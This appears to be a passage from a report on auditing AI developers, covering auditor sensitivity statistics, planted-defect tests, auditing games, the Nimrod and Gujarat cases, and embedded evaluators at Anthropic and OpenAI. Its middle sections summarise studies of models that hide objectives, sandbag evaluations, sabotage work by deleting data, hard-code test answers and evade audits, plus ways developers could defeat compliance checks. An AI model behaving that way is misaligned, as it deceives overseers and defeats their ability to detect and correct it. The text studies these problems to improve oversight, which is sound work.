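The sample sizes calculated earlier are minimums, because assessors miss some deviations. The developer may not show them the evidence, they may run out of time, or they may see a deviation and mistake it for compliance.

Withheld evidence is usually the easiest of these problems to handle, because auditors know what they asked for and did not get. If a developer refuses to show 20 of 200 files, the auditor can report the refusal as a scope limitation. Readers can then allow for the worst case, in which all 20 files contain deviations.

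Auditors can also tell when they have run short of time, because they can count the files nobody opened. Access to more documents can make this problem worse. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none. He thinks auditors mainly need access to people, who can presumably tell them which documents matter.

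Poor judgement is harder to correct because it leaves no trace. Suppose a framework requires staff to test a model's refusals with prompts that were not in its training data. The rule exists because a model can learn to refuse particular prompts and still answer similar ones. An assessor who knows only the rule will look for a file labelled "held-out prompts" and a signed statement that nobody trained on them. A developer could provide both, even if the file contained training prompts with a few words changed. An assessor who understands the reason for the rule would compare the prompts in the file with the training prompts.

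Assessors who don't know why a requirement works can check only the features someone told them to look for, and those are the features an imitator is most likely to copy. Giving them another week won't help, and they will record that they examined the item and found it sound.

### Assessor sensitivity in the arithmetic

Assessor sensitivity is the chance that an assessor who examines a deviation recognises it as one. A deviation is now caught only if it falls in the sample and the assessor also recognises it. If N is the number of items, n the sample, d the number of deviations and s the sensitivity, the chance of missing all the deviations is roughly

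(1 − s × n ÷ N)^d

The sample needed is therefore about the inspectors' earlier figure divided by s. The table gives exact results for the example developer, assuming ten of its 200 model changes are deviations.

| Assessor sensitivity | Chance that a sample of 51 reveals none | Changes to examine for 95% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 51 |
| 80% | 10% | 64 |
| 60% | 19% | 86 |
| 40% | 34% | 129 |
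| 20% | 59% | Impossible |

At 20% sensitivity, an assessor who examined all 200 changes would have an 11% chance of missing all ten deviations. If sensitivity is below about 26%, no sample size gives a 95% chance of catching at least one.

The formula also helps an auditor decide how long to spend on each item, because the result depends on sensitivity multiplied by sample size. Suppose an assessor can spend a full day on each of 51 changes, with 90% sensitivity, or half a day on each of 102. The slower plan is equivalent to judging about 46 changes perfectly. The faster plan is equivalent to about 61 if sensitivity falls to 60%, which makes it the better choice, but only about 41 if sensitivity falls to 40%.

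All of this assumes that an assessor who misses one deviation is no less likely to recognise the next. That is reasonable for slips of attention, but it fails when the assessor doesn't understand the subject. Someone who can't see what is wrong with one set of reworded prompts won't see it in the other nine either.

If there is a 30% chance that the developer's imitation is a kind the assessor can never recognise, the chance of detection falls to 70% of what it would otherwise be. A sample of 86, which gave 95% detection at 60% sensitivity, now gives 67%. Examining all 200 changes raises this to 70%, the most the assessor can achieve alone.

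This greatly weakens a clean result. If the auditor starts out thinking ten deviations and none are equally likely, a clean sample of 86 changes would normally lower the probability of ten deviations to 5%. With the 30% blind spot, the probability falls only to 25%, and examining the other 114 changes would reduce it only to 23%. The auditor would do better to spend that time finding an assessor with different knowledge.

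### Planting defects

The most direct way to measure sensitivity is to plant defects and count how many the assessors find. Someone outside the audit team copies 20 genuine files, introduces one defect into each, and mixes them with other files. For example, a risk assessment might carry the fingerprint of an older model, or a set of minutes might count a member who had left the meeting. The assessors know that the files may include planted defects, but not how many or which. If they have already frozen the records, they could identify an altered file by its fingerprint, so the test is simplest to run as a separate exercise on copies.

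Twenty defects give only a rough estimate of sensitivity. If the assessors find 12, the estimate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 39% to 78%. For the example developer, the sample needed could then be anywhere from about 66 to 134 changes, and a cautious auditor would plan for the larger number. If the assessors find 60 defects out of 100, the interval narrows to between 50% and 69%.

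The average can also hide a blind spot. Suppose one assessor recognises any defect 60% of the time, while another always recognises 60% of the types of defect and never recognises the rest. Both would score about 60%. But if a developer had ten deviations of a single, randomly chosen type and each assessor examined them all, the first would almost certainly find at least one, while the second would have a 40% chance of finding none. Auditors should therefore plant several defects of each type and report the results by type.

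Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, tested an AI auditor in this way. They trained eight models to predict how stroke patients would fare, then made 24 copies, each with one planted flaw. Some copies underestimated the risk for a group of patients, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and others had an implausible jump in risk at a particular age, blood pressure or time since the stroke. The auditor, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could query the models for predictions but had no access to their internals. It audited each model three times without being told about any planted flaws.

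GPT-6 Astra found the flaw in 69 of 72 audits, or 96%. The confidence interval is wide, from 80% to 99%, because three audits of the same model are not independent. A simple program found all 24 flaws, but Liu and Yang wrote it knowing which kinds of flaw to look for.

The AI auditor also reported many other problems. Liu and Yang could check 1,089 of these reports, and 60% of those failed a test the researchers had set in advance. Most of the failed reports described something that was in the model but too small to count. Of the 1,089, 15% described something that wasn't there.

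False alarms matter because anyone can achieve 100% sensitivity by flagging everything. Among the example developer's 200 changes, an assessor who recognises 96% of deviations but also flags a tenth of sound items would flag about ten real deviations and 19 sound changes. Somebody would have to investigate all 29. A planted-defect test should therefore include files known to be sound, and the auditor should report both error rates.

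The people running the test also need to check the planted defects. Before their first audit, Liu and Yang found and fixed a defect that had almost no effect on its model, as well as error messages in their software that could reveal the code that added the defects. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 language models that other people had trained to misbehave in specific ways, and only seven showed the behaviour clearly enough to meet criteria fixed beforehand. If an auditor missed the behaviour in one of the other six, there may have been little to find.

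Even carefully designed planted defects measure only how well assessors recognise the kinds of imitation that the designers thought of, and a developer may have invented a kind they didn't.

### Examining the same items twice

Auditors can also estimate sensitivity from real deviations through blind re-examination. A second assessor receives some of the items the first one passed, mixed with those the first one flagged, and doesn't know which are which.

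Suppose the first assessor examined all 200 changes, flagged eight real deviations and passed the other 192. A second assessor receives those eight mixed with a random 64 of the 192. The second assessor recognises six of the eight, which suggests a sensitivity of 75%, and finds two new deviations among the 64. At that sensitivity, the 64 probably contain about 2.7 deviations. They are a third of the passed changes, so the first assessor probably missed about eight in all and found about eight of 16, a sensitivity of 50%. The true figure may be lower, because the eight flagged deviations were probably the easier ones to recognise.

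Two independent teams can also estimate how many deviations they missed if both examine everything and compare their findings only at the end. If team A finds six deviations, team B finds five, and three appear on both lists, A found three of B's five (60%) and B found three of A's six (50%). The method used earlier to estimate missing model changes gives an estimated total of 6 × 5 ÷ 3 = 10 deviations. The teams found eight between them, so about two remain.

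Both methods fail when the assessors share a blind spot. If neither team can recognise reworded prompts, both lists will omit those deviations, and the teams' close agreement will make both look highly sensitive. The teams should therefore have different training. A second team from the same firm using the same checklist will mainly catch what the first missed through inattention. Someone also has to settle disagreements, since a deviation that only the second team reports may be that team's mistake.

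### Searching for hidden objectives

Researchers have used auditing games to measure how well auditors find deliberately hidden behaviour in AI models. One team trains a model to have a specific fault, and another tries to discover it without knowing what it is. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method to test whether audits of a model's aims can be trusted. The researchers trained their model to conceal its aim of exploiting errors in the scoring system used to train AI models. Three of four human teams found this aim, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

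Later exercises varied the auditors, their access and how hard the model tried to hide.

| Exercise | What the auditors had to find | Auditors and access | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | One concealed objective | Four human teams | Three teams succeeded |
| Anthropic | The same objective | AI agent with chat, a search tool for training data and tools for reading the model's internals | 13% of single runs; 42% when many runs were combined |
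| Taylor and colleagues | Which of five models were hiding abilities | Three or four people, 160 hours of work in total, with access to internals | One of five models classified correctly |
| Taylor and colleagues, second phase | The same | 80 more hours, with permission to train the models | Two of five |
| Treutlein and colleagues | Which of five models were saboteurs that made no effort to hide | One person with an AI agent, two hours | Five of five |
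| Sheshadri and colleagues | One of 14 behaviours in each of 56 models | AI agent with chat alone | 35.5% |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | The same | AI agent with the best extra tool | 58.0% |

Audit results depend heavily on whether the model conceals its behaviour. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's audit on three models trained to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, and on two harmless models. The human auditor put the probability of being a saboteur above 97% for each of the three saboteurs and below 50% for each harmless model. None of the saboteurs had been trained to evade the audit, so the result is weak evidence that the audit would catch a model that tries to.

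*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute and its partners to test whether auditors could detect sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities during a test. Two of the five models sandbagged, and the other three had harmless oddities meant to mislead the auditors. The auditors were specialists who had prepared their methods beforehand, but in the first phase they flagged all three harmless models and missed one of the sandbaggers. Taylor and colleagues warn that one team and a handful of models can't give a reliable detection rate, but the exercise shows that a good imitation can fool experts with considerable access.

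Sheshadri and colleagues come closest to separating whether auditors see the evidence from whether they can interpret it. They gave their AI agent tools that often surfaced direct evidence of the hidden behaviour, but the agent failed to identify it. One model became drastically more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and although summaries of its conversations described this plainly, the agent mistook the pattern for flattery. Another model cheated on programming tasks by hard-coding the expected answers. When one tool pointed to competitive programming, the agent responded with generic questions about puzzles and code.

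On the models hardest to audit, the agent's average success rate across all the tools was 22.2%, and it did worse with most tools than with chat alone. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that is now outdated, so current AI auditors would probably do better. But it was allowed ten guesses per model, and a compliance auditor can't put ten alternative findings in a report.

### The Nimrod safety case

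On 2 September 2006, a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a very hot pipe. The aircraft had a safety case, a document meant to identify every serious hazard and show how the operators control each one. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had done most of the work on it, and QinetiQ was the independent adviser.

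*The Nimrod Review* (2009), the official inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss of RAF Nimrod XV230. According to the executive summary, reproduced in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", including the one that probably destroyed the aircraft. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that the work was complete and deliberately did not disclose how much remained. QinetiQ sent someone inadequately briefed to the critical meeting, asked no intelligent questions, and later signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports.

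QinetiQ didn't need special expertise to catch this. With 40% of hazards marked open, a reviewer who read five random entries would have had a 92% chance of finding at least one open hazard.

The Ministry of Defence team responsible for the aircraft then failed in a different way. It considered the fire risk when it went through the outstanding hazards, but misjudged it as "Tolerable". The review attributes this to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Reading more of the file would not have corrected that assumption.

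Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, adds that the engineers and crews at the Nimrod's home base had no part in writing the safety case, and few knew it existed. He also complains that audits of safety cases tended to examine the process and not the substance. A former railway inspector had made the same complaint to an earlier inquiry into a rail crash, saying that auditors "tended to chase paper trails". The inspector thought they did this partly because they lacked skill, and partly because they believed their job was only to check compliance with the accepted safety case.

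An AI auditor can reduce this risk by asking the people who work with a system every day what worries them about it, then checking whether the risk assessment covers those worries. If the engineers who run an internal model name a hazard that the assessment doesn't mention, the auditor has found a gap that the documents alone would not reveal.

### Who can do this work in 2026

Demand for AI auditors is growing faster than the supply of trained auditors. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the Illinois audit requirement before the legislature passed it, as Zimmermann (2026) reports in *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*. The White House accord has added to the demand. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators in AI companies to verify a slowdown in development.

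In *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, a column for accountants, Bramwell (2026) writes that the law "describes a profession that does not exist". This is only a slight exaggeration. Accounting firms know how to sample records and test controls, and research organisations know how to test models, but an Illinois audit needs both skills. Chiodo told Krywko that an audit team should match the development team role for role, because it can't audit a role that none of its members understands. By that standard, a team of accountants and one machine-learning expert couldn't audit several roles, perhaps including those covering biological risk and the security of model weights.

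Governments would need many of the same people. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared nine auditing systems in industries such as aviation, finance and medical software. They estimate that public bodies in a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of employees to audit advanced AI. They call this a rough first estimate, and they made it before any of the current audit duties existed.

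The shortage also makes it harder to measure sensitivity. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* says it is nearly impossible to recruit enough expert auditors for statistically meaningful results. A person who has learned the answer to an auditing game also can't play it again. Few audit firms will be able to spare a second specialist team to find out what the first one missed.

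### Specialists and AI tools

The Illinois Act allows an audit firm to hire specialists for subjects its own staff can't judge. Stein and colleagues treat collecting evidence and judging it as separate steps that different bodies can perform. Generalists could therefore gather the records and confirm they are genuine, while the scarce specialists judge whether the work was any good. The specialists may have ties to the developers, which the auditor has to manage.

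How the firm divides the work matters as much as whom it hires. If generalists send specialists only the items that look suspicious, the specialists won't see good copies, which don't look suspicious. Suppose ten of the example developer's 200 changes are deviations, and the generalists flag six of them and nothing else. Specialists who see only those six can't find the other four. If they also examine a random 50 of the 194 changes that the generalists passed, they have a 70% chance of seeing at least one of the four.

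AI tools mainly solve the problem of assessors' limited time. Liu and Yang's auditor took a median of 16 minutes per model, so an audit firm could have an AI read all 200 files and all the meeting minutes. It is less certain whether AI can make up for missing expertise. An AI may know far more biology than an accountant, but repeated runs can share the same mistake. Anthropic found that its agent tended to fixate on early hypotheses. Combining many runs helped, but the agent still failed more often than it succeeded.

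A person should also read the individual findings, not just the AI's summary. In Treutlein and colleagues' exercise, the AI agent produced about 2,100 test conversations and almost always flagged sabotage correctly in its notes on each one. But these warnings disappeared when it combined its notes into an overall report, which exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The human auditor caught the other two by reading the conversations with the highest scores for concerning behaviour.

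An AI tool's error rates can change with its instructions. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports that the context given to automated auditors can affect what they draw out of a model. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), an AI auditor read answers from models that had been forbidden to deny having goals, and it rarely recognised when a model had no hidden behaviour. An audit firm should measure a tool's sensitivity and false-alarm rate with the same instructions it will use in the real audit, and measure them again after any change.

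### Requirements that assessors can judge

Regulators and developers can also rewrite a requirement so that the available assessors can check it. In Taylor and colleagues' exercise, auditors could not reliably tell which models were hiding their abilities (sandbagging), but training a sandbagging model on a single correct example from the test restored its full performance. Some harmless models improved too, so the training was better at removing sandbagging than at identifying it. A standard could therefore require developers to train a copy of the model on a few correct examples before recording its score. An assessor could check that score by repeating the procedure, without deciding whether the model had been sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues caution that models which sandbag for their own reasons may be harder to correct than the ones built for the exercise.

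Each such rewrite gives a developer something new to imitate.

| What the standard is trying to achieve | A version that more assessors can check | How a developer could comply and defeat the purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores reflect the model's full abilities | Staff train a copy on correct examples before the test | Choose examples unlike the test questions |
| Safety tests use prompts the model hasn't learned | Software finds less than 1% overlap between test and training prompts | Reword the prompts until the software no longer matches them |
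| The safety committee thinks critically | The minutes record at least one objection and the reply | Record a trivial objection every time |

Taylor and colleagues' results suggest that the trick in the first row would work, because training a model on tasks where it was not sandbagging did not restore its performance on the tasks where it was. The third row is the weakest rewrite because it replaces a judgement about quality with a count. Over several years, it would probably produce the kind of paperwork that Haddon-Cave criticised.

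A standard can limit partial imitation by stating the purpose next to the step that assessors check, so that a developer who performs the step but defeats its purpose has still deviated. Somebody then has to judge whether the purpose was met, but only for a sample. Generalists could check the step for all 200 changes while a specialist judges a random 20 in full. If ten of the 200 met the wording but defeated the purpose, and the specialist could recognise them, the specialist would have a 66% chance of catching at least one.

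## Keeping auditors independent and checking their work

An auditor who recognises a deviation may still leave it out of the report. When the developer chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor could lose next year's contract over a harsh report. Even without a bribe, the auditor can accept a weak explanation for a missing review, or decide that a deviation isn't material, and sincerely believe the decision was fair.

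Suppose an auditor earns $1 million a year in profit from each client, and a harsh report lowers the chance that the client renews from 90% to 50%. If a client deserves a harsh report, writing it costs the auditor an expected $400,000 in next year's profit. If nobody checks the auditor's work, the auditor can avoid that loss without penalty by writing a lenient report.

Now suppose a regulator rechecks one audit in five, always notices leniency, and bans a lenient auditor for a year. A lenient auditor with four clients has a one-in-five chance of losing $4 million, an expected loss of $800,000, which is more than it gains from leniency. With one client, the expected loss is only $200,000, which is less than the gain. Many AI auditors will have very few clients, because there are few frontier developers.

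### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from pollution control in India. Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required its most polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. The plant hires a private auditor, who visits three times, measures the pollution and reports to the state regulator. As safeguards, the rules required auditors to renew their certification every two years, barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and allowed the regulator to decertify anyone who filed a false report.

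The system still worked badly. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost roughly 40,000. At the price plants paid, many auditors probably weren't taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years. Their sample was all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They chose 233 at random for the new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

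- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically ten days after the auditor. Auditors knew the percentage but not which readings.
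- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. They found that 29% of audits there falsely reported pollution as within the legal limit, often with readings just below it. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report compliance falsely, which brings the rate down to about 6%.

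Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms in the second year. The results held when Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself, so the improvement came from the same firms reporting truthfully more often under the new incentives, rather than from hiring more honest firms.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. This makes sense because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so an honest report exposed them to the most punishment.

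The experiment tested the four parts as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. Without rechecks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still skip the measurements, and a reputation for leniency would still attract clients if auditors weren't randomly assigned. The new system also didn't address plants that avoided audits altogether, and roughly three in ten plants in each group filed no report in a typical year.

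### What would work with few developers and few auditors

The central pool would be the easiest part to copy. A state could charge each developer a fee and use the money to pay auditors at a rate that covers the work. Until then, disclosing audit fees would help, because outsiders could notice when an audit is suspiciously cheap.

Random assignment is harder when few firms can do the audit. The Gujarat experiment had 42 audit firms in its first year. If only four firms can audit a frontier developer, and two of them have recently advised it, only two are left to choose from. A regulator could instead appoint an auditor for a single three-year term that the developer can't end early or renew. The auditor would then have no hope of renewal, and would have time to learn the developer's systems. The regulator would also have to stop the auditor from selling the developer other services, since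 the hope of a consulting contract can bias the auditor in the same way as the hope of renewal.

Rechecking should work well if the regulator rechecks individual items rather than whole audits. With six developers, rechecking a fifth of all audits would mean only about one recheck a year. But if an auditor examined 51 model changes and wrongly passed six, a second team that rechecked a random ten of the 51 would have a 75% chance of including at least one of the six. The engineering colleges in Gujarat weren't allowed to audit the plants in the experiment, so they weren't competing with the auditors for work. University groups and government institutes could recheck AI audits on the same terms.

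Paying auditors for accuracy is the part least suited to AI audits. Two competent people who measure sulphur dioxide at the same chimney should get similar numbers. Two AI auditors should likewise agree about dates and test scores, but they may reasonably disagree about whether a risk assessment was good. If an auditor's pay depended on matching a second opinion, the auditor would have a reason to guess that opinion and would lose money for noticing something the other assessor missed. A regulator should therefore link pay to accuracy only for facts that a second person can measure.

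### Inspecting the auditors' own work

American accountants already check one another through peer review, in which an outside accountant examines a sample of a firm's work. In May 2026 the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) told its reviewers how to handle near-identical SOC 2 reports, the kind of security report at issue in the Delve case. Reviewers often can't detect this duplication from a single file, according to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. They should ask how the firm uses compliance software and whether it finished its audits implausibly fast.

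If the answers are worrying, the reviewer may select several files, often about five, from different partners in the firm. The reviewer compares the reports with each other and with the previous year's, looking for identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests. If the firm didn't adapt its work to each client and so failed to meet professional standards, the reviewer will probably class the audits as "nonconforming". The firm may then have to change its quality controls or let an outsider review its finished work. Sometimes a specialist also checks the peer reviewer's conclusion.

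A reviewer can usually catch an audit firm that copies most of its reports by checking five at random. If 60% of the reports are copies of one another, a sample of five has a 91% chance of including at least two of the copies. The chance falls to 26% if only 20% are copies. A firm that audits AI developers may have fewer than five clients, so its reviewer would need to compare the sections on different models and the reports from different years.

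The PCAOB inspects the auditors of listed companies. In 2024 it found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinions in 39% of the audits it examined, down from 46% in 2023. It selects many audits because they look risky, so the rate across all audits is probably lower. These failures occurred even though the auditors work under much more settled rules than AI auditors do and know that their work may be inspected.

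A regulator could inspect an AI audit in a similar way. Its staff would repeat ten of the auditor's 51 checks and reach their own conclusions before reading the auditor's. They would then read the working papers, which record what the auditor examined and the reasons for each conclusion. Someone experienced who wasn't involved in the audit should be able to follow the reasoning from the evidence to the conclusion. The staff could also check time sheets. If an auditor reports tracing ten model changes from start to finish, at about a day each, but recorded only 30 hours of work, some of the traces were probably superficial.

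Finally, the regulator would compare the auditor's reports on different clients. In Gujarat, one sign of false reporting was the surplus of readings just below the limit, which nobody could have seen in a single report. Similarly, the regulator would have reason to look more closely at an AI auditor whose clients all finish one deviation short of failing.

Auditors' work is hard to inspect in Illinois because no state body is responsible for doing so, and a developer can stop its auditor from taking notes or removing documents. The audit contract could solve part of this problem. The auditor could write full working papers on the developer's premises, leave them there, and keep only their digital fingerprints. A later inspector could then read the papers and use the fingerprints to confirm that nobody had changed them.

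### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators in AI companies and promised them lasting, employee-like access to Anthropic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise, but the two companies have since acted rather differently.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had begun to receive this access. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), they use company equipment and internal tools, but Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings.

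A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors, each with a narrower task. The table draws on the assessors' announcements and on Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), which quotes the terms at length.

| Assessor | Task | What the company controls |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Assess risks, with employee-like access | Can require some redactions but can't veto a report |
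| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Find out whether models try to subvert human control and whether OpenAI would notice; six people for four months | Can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run based on trial and reward | Agrees the run, access and resources; METR sets its own priorities within them |
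| Transluce at OpenAI | Review OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour; six weeks | Approves the staff, decides requests for more access, can request redactions |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Study the inner workings of models during training | Its researchers are the main audience; Goodfire also publishes some findings |

OpenAI's arrangement doesn't meet Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that this kind of assessment has no standards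 yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

The limits on conversations matter most for compliance. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. An engineer who wants to report a skipped safety review therefore can't do so in confidence. Apollo can't publish what it learns from staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours but also gives it a say over the evidence most likely to embarrass it.

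None of these arrangements is a full compliance audit. METR's work at Anthropic could come closest, because Amodei's promise included checking that the company keeps its safety commitments. The OpenAI assessors mainly study how models behave and whether OpenAI's tests and monitoring would catch bad behaviour. Favourable reports from all four would still not show whether OpenAI's safety committee reviewed every release.

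OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms for outside reviewers have improved. The sample contracts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) required outside testers to get written approval before publishing anything. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review or redact any part of it. They report that Anthropic made no redactions and that none of their conclusions changed.

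Taking no payment doesn't make an assessor fully independent. Transluce accepts no money from OpenAI for the pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce hopes to return in early 2027 with broader access, and the two haven't settled the details. The hope of more access can influence an assessor that needs it to do its work, just as the hope of another contract can influence an accounting firm.

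### What a reader can infer from silence

If a company can veto reports, the published ones are a biased sample. Suppose assessors write five favourable and five unfavourable reviews, and the company blocks three of the unfavourable ones. Readers see seven reviews, five of them (71%) favourable, and may never learn that the other three existed.

A company's right to redact a review does less damage if the assessor can say that the company has redacted something. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended on the missing material. METR says the review describes every redaction that was important to its conclusions, so if it describes none, a reader who trusts METR has evidence that nothing important to those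 conclusions was redacted.

In the same review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Publishing this disagreement is some evidence of independence, since an assessor that wanted only to please the company would have left it out. The evidence is limited because METR accepted the company's main conclusion.

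Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so readers cannot infer from their absence in the public report whether those models behave well or badly. Transluce has promised to list the access it requested and what OpenAI declined, which would show readers some of the gaps. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can act on them but is not an outside regulator.

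The lack of a published report may also just mean that it is too early. Transluce's six weeks began in early December, so nobody should expect a report before mid-January. OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). That delay is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but harder to justify for a missed safety review, which the company can't undo and nobody can exploit. With a fixed limit on every delay, such as 90 days, readers would know when a missing report had become suspicious.

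### Licences and an overseer for auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting auditors at several levels and in particular specialities. They would also create an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit modelled on the PCAOB. This nonprofit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. To protect independence, they recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties, that standard contracts stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor, and that people wait before moving between auditing and industry.

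Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes a Virginia law, HB 797, that requires a state commission to recommend how to license independent verification organisations, the private bodies that would audit AI companies. Virginia's legislature could consider a licensing bill in early 2027. In California, a state agency will bring together interested groups to develop the standards that SB 813 requires for these organisations.

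Certified auditors in Gujarat still filed many false reports, which is a reason not to rely on licences alone. Licensing can keep out unqualified people, but it deters leniency only if someone rechecks auditors' work and sometimes withdraws a licence.

*The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) argues that a standard written today is unlikely to be adequate in a year because AI systems change so quickly, and that competing standards would let weak audits pass as good ones. It calls for a permanent board that keeps revising the methods. Auditors still need a fixed rule to judge last year's conduct, so such a board should apply each revision only to work done after a set date.

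Oversight adds to the price of audits that are already expensive. Suppose an audit costs $3 million and rechecking adds another fifth, for a total of $3.6 million. That is 0.7% of yearly revenue for a developer at Illinois's $500 million threshold, but only 0.04% for one with revenue of $10 billion. A charge based on revenue would spread the cost more fairly. The shortage of specialists is a harder problem than the money, because experts who are inspecting auditors are unavailable to do audits. Waiting periods make the shortage worse. An overseer could start with a small staff and bring in academics for particular questions.

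Supporters of certification reply that it would benefit good companies. Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, argue that buyers can't distinguish trustworthy AI systems from imitations, so they discount every company's claims and careful companies get little reward. They cite a survey of 56 venture capital practitioners in which 73% thought stronger responsible AI practices made financial success more likely, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. Buyers and investors could rely on an independent certificate instead of their own assessment. But a lenient auditor's certificate looks the same as a strict auditor's, so buyers would need somebody to check the certifiers first.

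An assessor can be captured, meaning that it comes to share the interests of the company it assesses. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers "No". METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke its access at any time.

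Anthropic would presumably point to its own criteria, one of which is that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company. METR's candour and published disagreement also count in its favour. But the objection that Anthropic can revoke access is hard to answer. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't send its supervisor away for writing a critical report. A contract requiring Anthropic to give months of notice and a public reason before revoking access would help, and a legal right of access for the assessor would help more.

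An overseer can be captured as well, especially if it recruits mostly from the companies and auditors it regulates. Publishing its inspection results would make capture easier to notice, because outsiders could see if it passed every audit for several years while journalists and whistleblowers kept finding violations.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing is premature. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and researchers can't develop any if they must rely on the private judgement of a few assessors. Anthropic answers that publishing some of the evidence would help malicious people or reveal commercial secrets, so evaluators should study it in private and publish their reasoning.

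Cotra's objection is strong for judgements about risk, where experts disagree and need to see one another's evidence, but weaker for most compliance questions. An auditor can establish that a committee met two days after a release, rather than before it, without a mature science of AI risk. Auditors could therefore publish findings about dates, attendance and missing tests almost in full, and redact only things like dangerous test prompts and security details. The overseer should receive the complete report, so that at least one body outside the company can judge whether each redaction was necessary.

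## Deciding whether the evidence is enough

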